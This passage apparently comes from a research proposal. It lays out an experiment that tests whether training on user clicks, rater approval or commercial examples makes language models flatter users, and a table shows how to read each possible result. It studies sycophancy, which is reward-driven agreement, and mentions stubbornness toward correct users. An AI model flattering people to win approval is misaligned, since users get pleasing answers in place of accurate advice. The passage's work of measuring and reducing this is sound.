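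This gives eight models, plus two controls that stop before preference training. All eight should train on the same number of pairs with the same restraint, β. That number has to be large, because a small trial could easily miss an effect that a full-sized one would find. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, 10,000 pairs hardly changed Olmo 3, while 100,000 changed it a great deal.

The researchers would then apply the proposed release tests to every model. About 1,500 test messages per model should usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points when the rates are near 40%. But two training runs on identical data can also differ by chance, so each of the eight models needs several training runs.

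| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the user-trained models flatter much more than their controls | Collecting users' clicks is the main problem, and a public operator can refuse to do it |
| Users and ordinary raters produce equal increases, validity-checked raters a smaller one | Approval teaches flattery whoever pays, and better instructions for raters help |
| Models with commercial examples flatter more under every judge | Public developers inherit much of the problem and need other sources of answers |
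| Commercial examples matter only when users are the judges | The two causes reinforce each other, so removing either would help |
| The charter judge produces as much flattery as ordinary raters | The rubric or the judge model rewards agreement |
| All eight flatter about as much as the controls | The cause lies earlier, in the base model or in fine-tuning itself |
| Flattery falls only where the model also rejects correct users | The training has produced stubbornness rather than better judgement |

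More than one of these results could occur together. The experiment tests only the effects of training. To study how the commercial motive affects release decisions, researchers could give two groups of managers the same eight models and test results. They would tell one group to maximise return visits and the other to maximise the quality of advice, then compare which models each group chooses.
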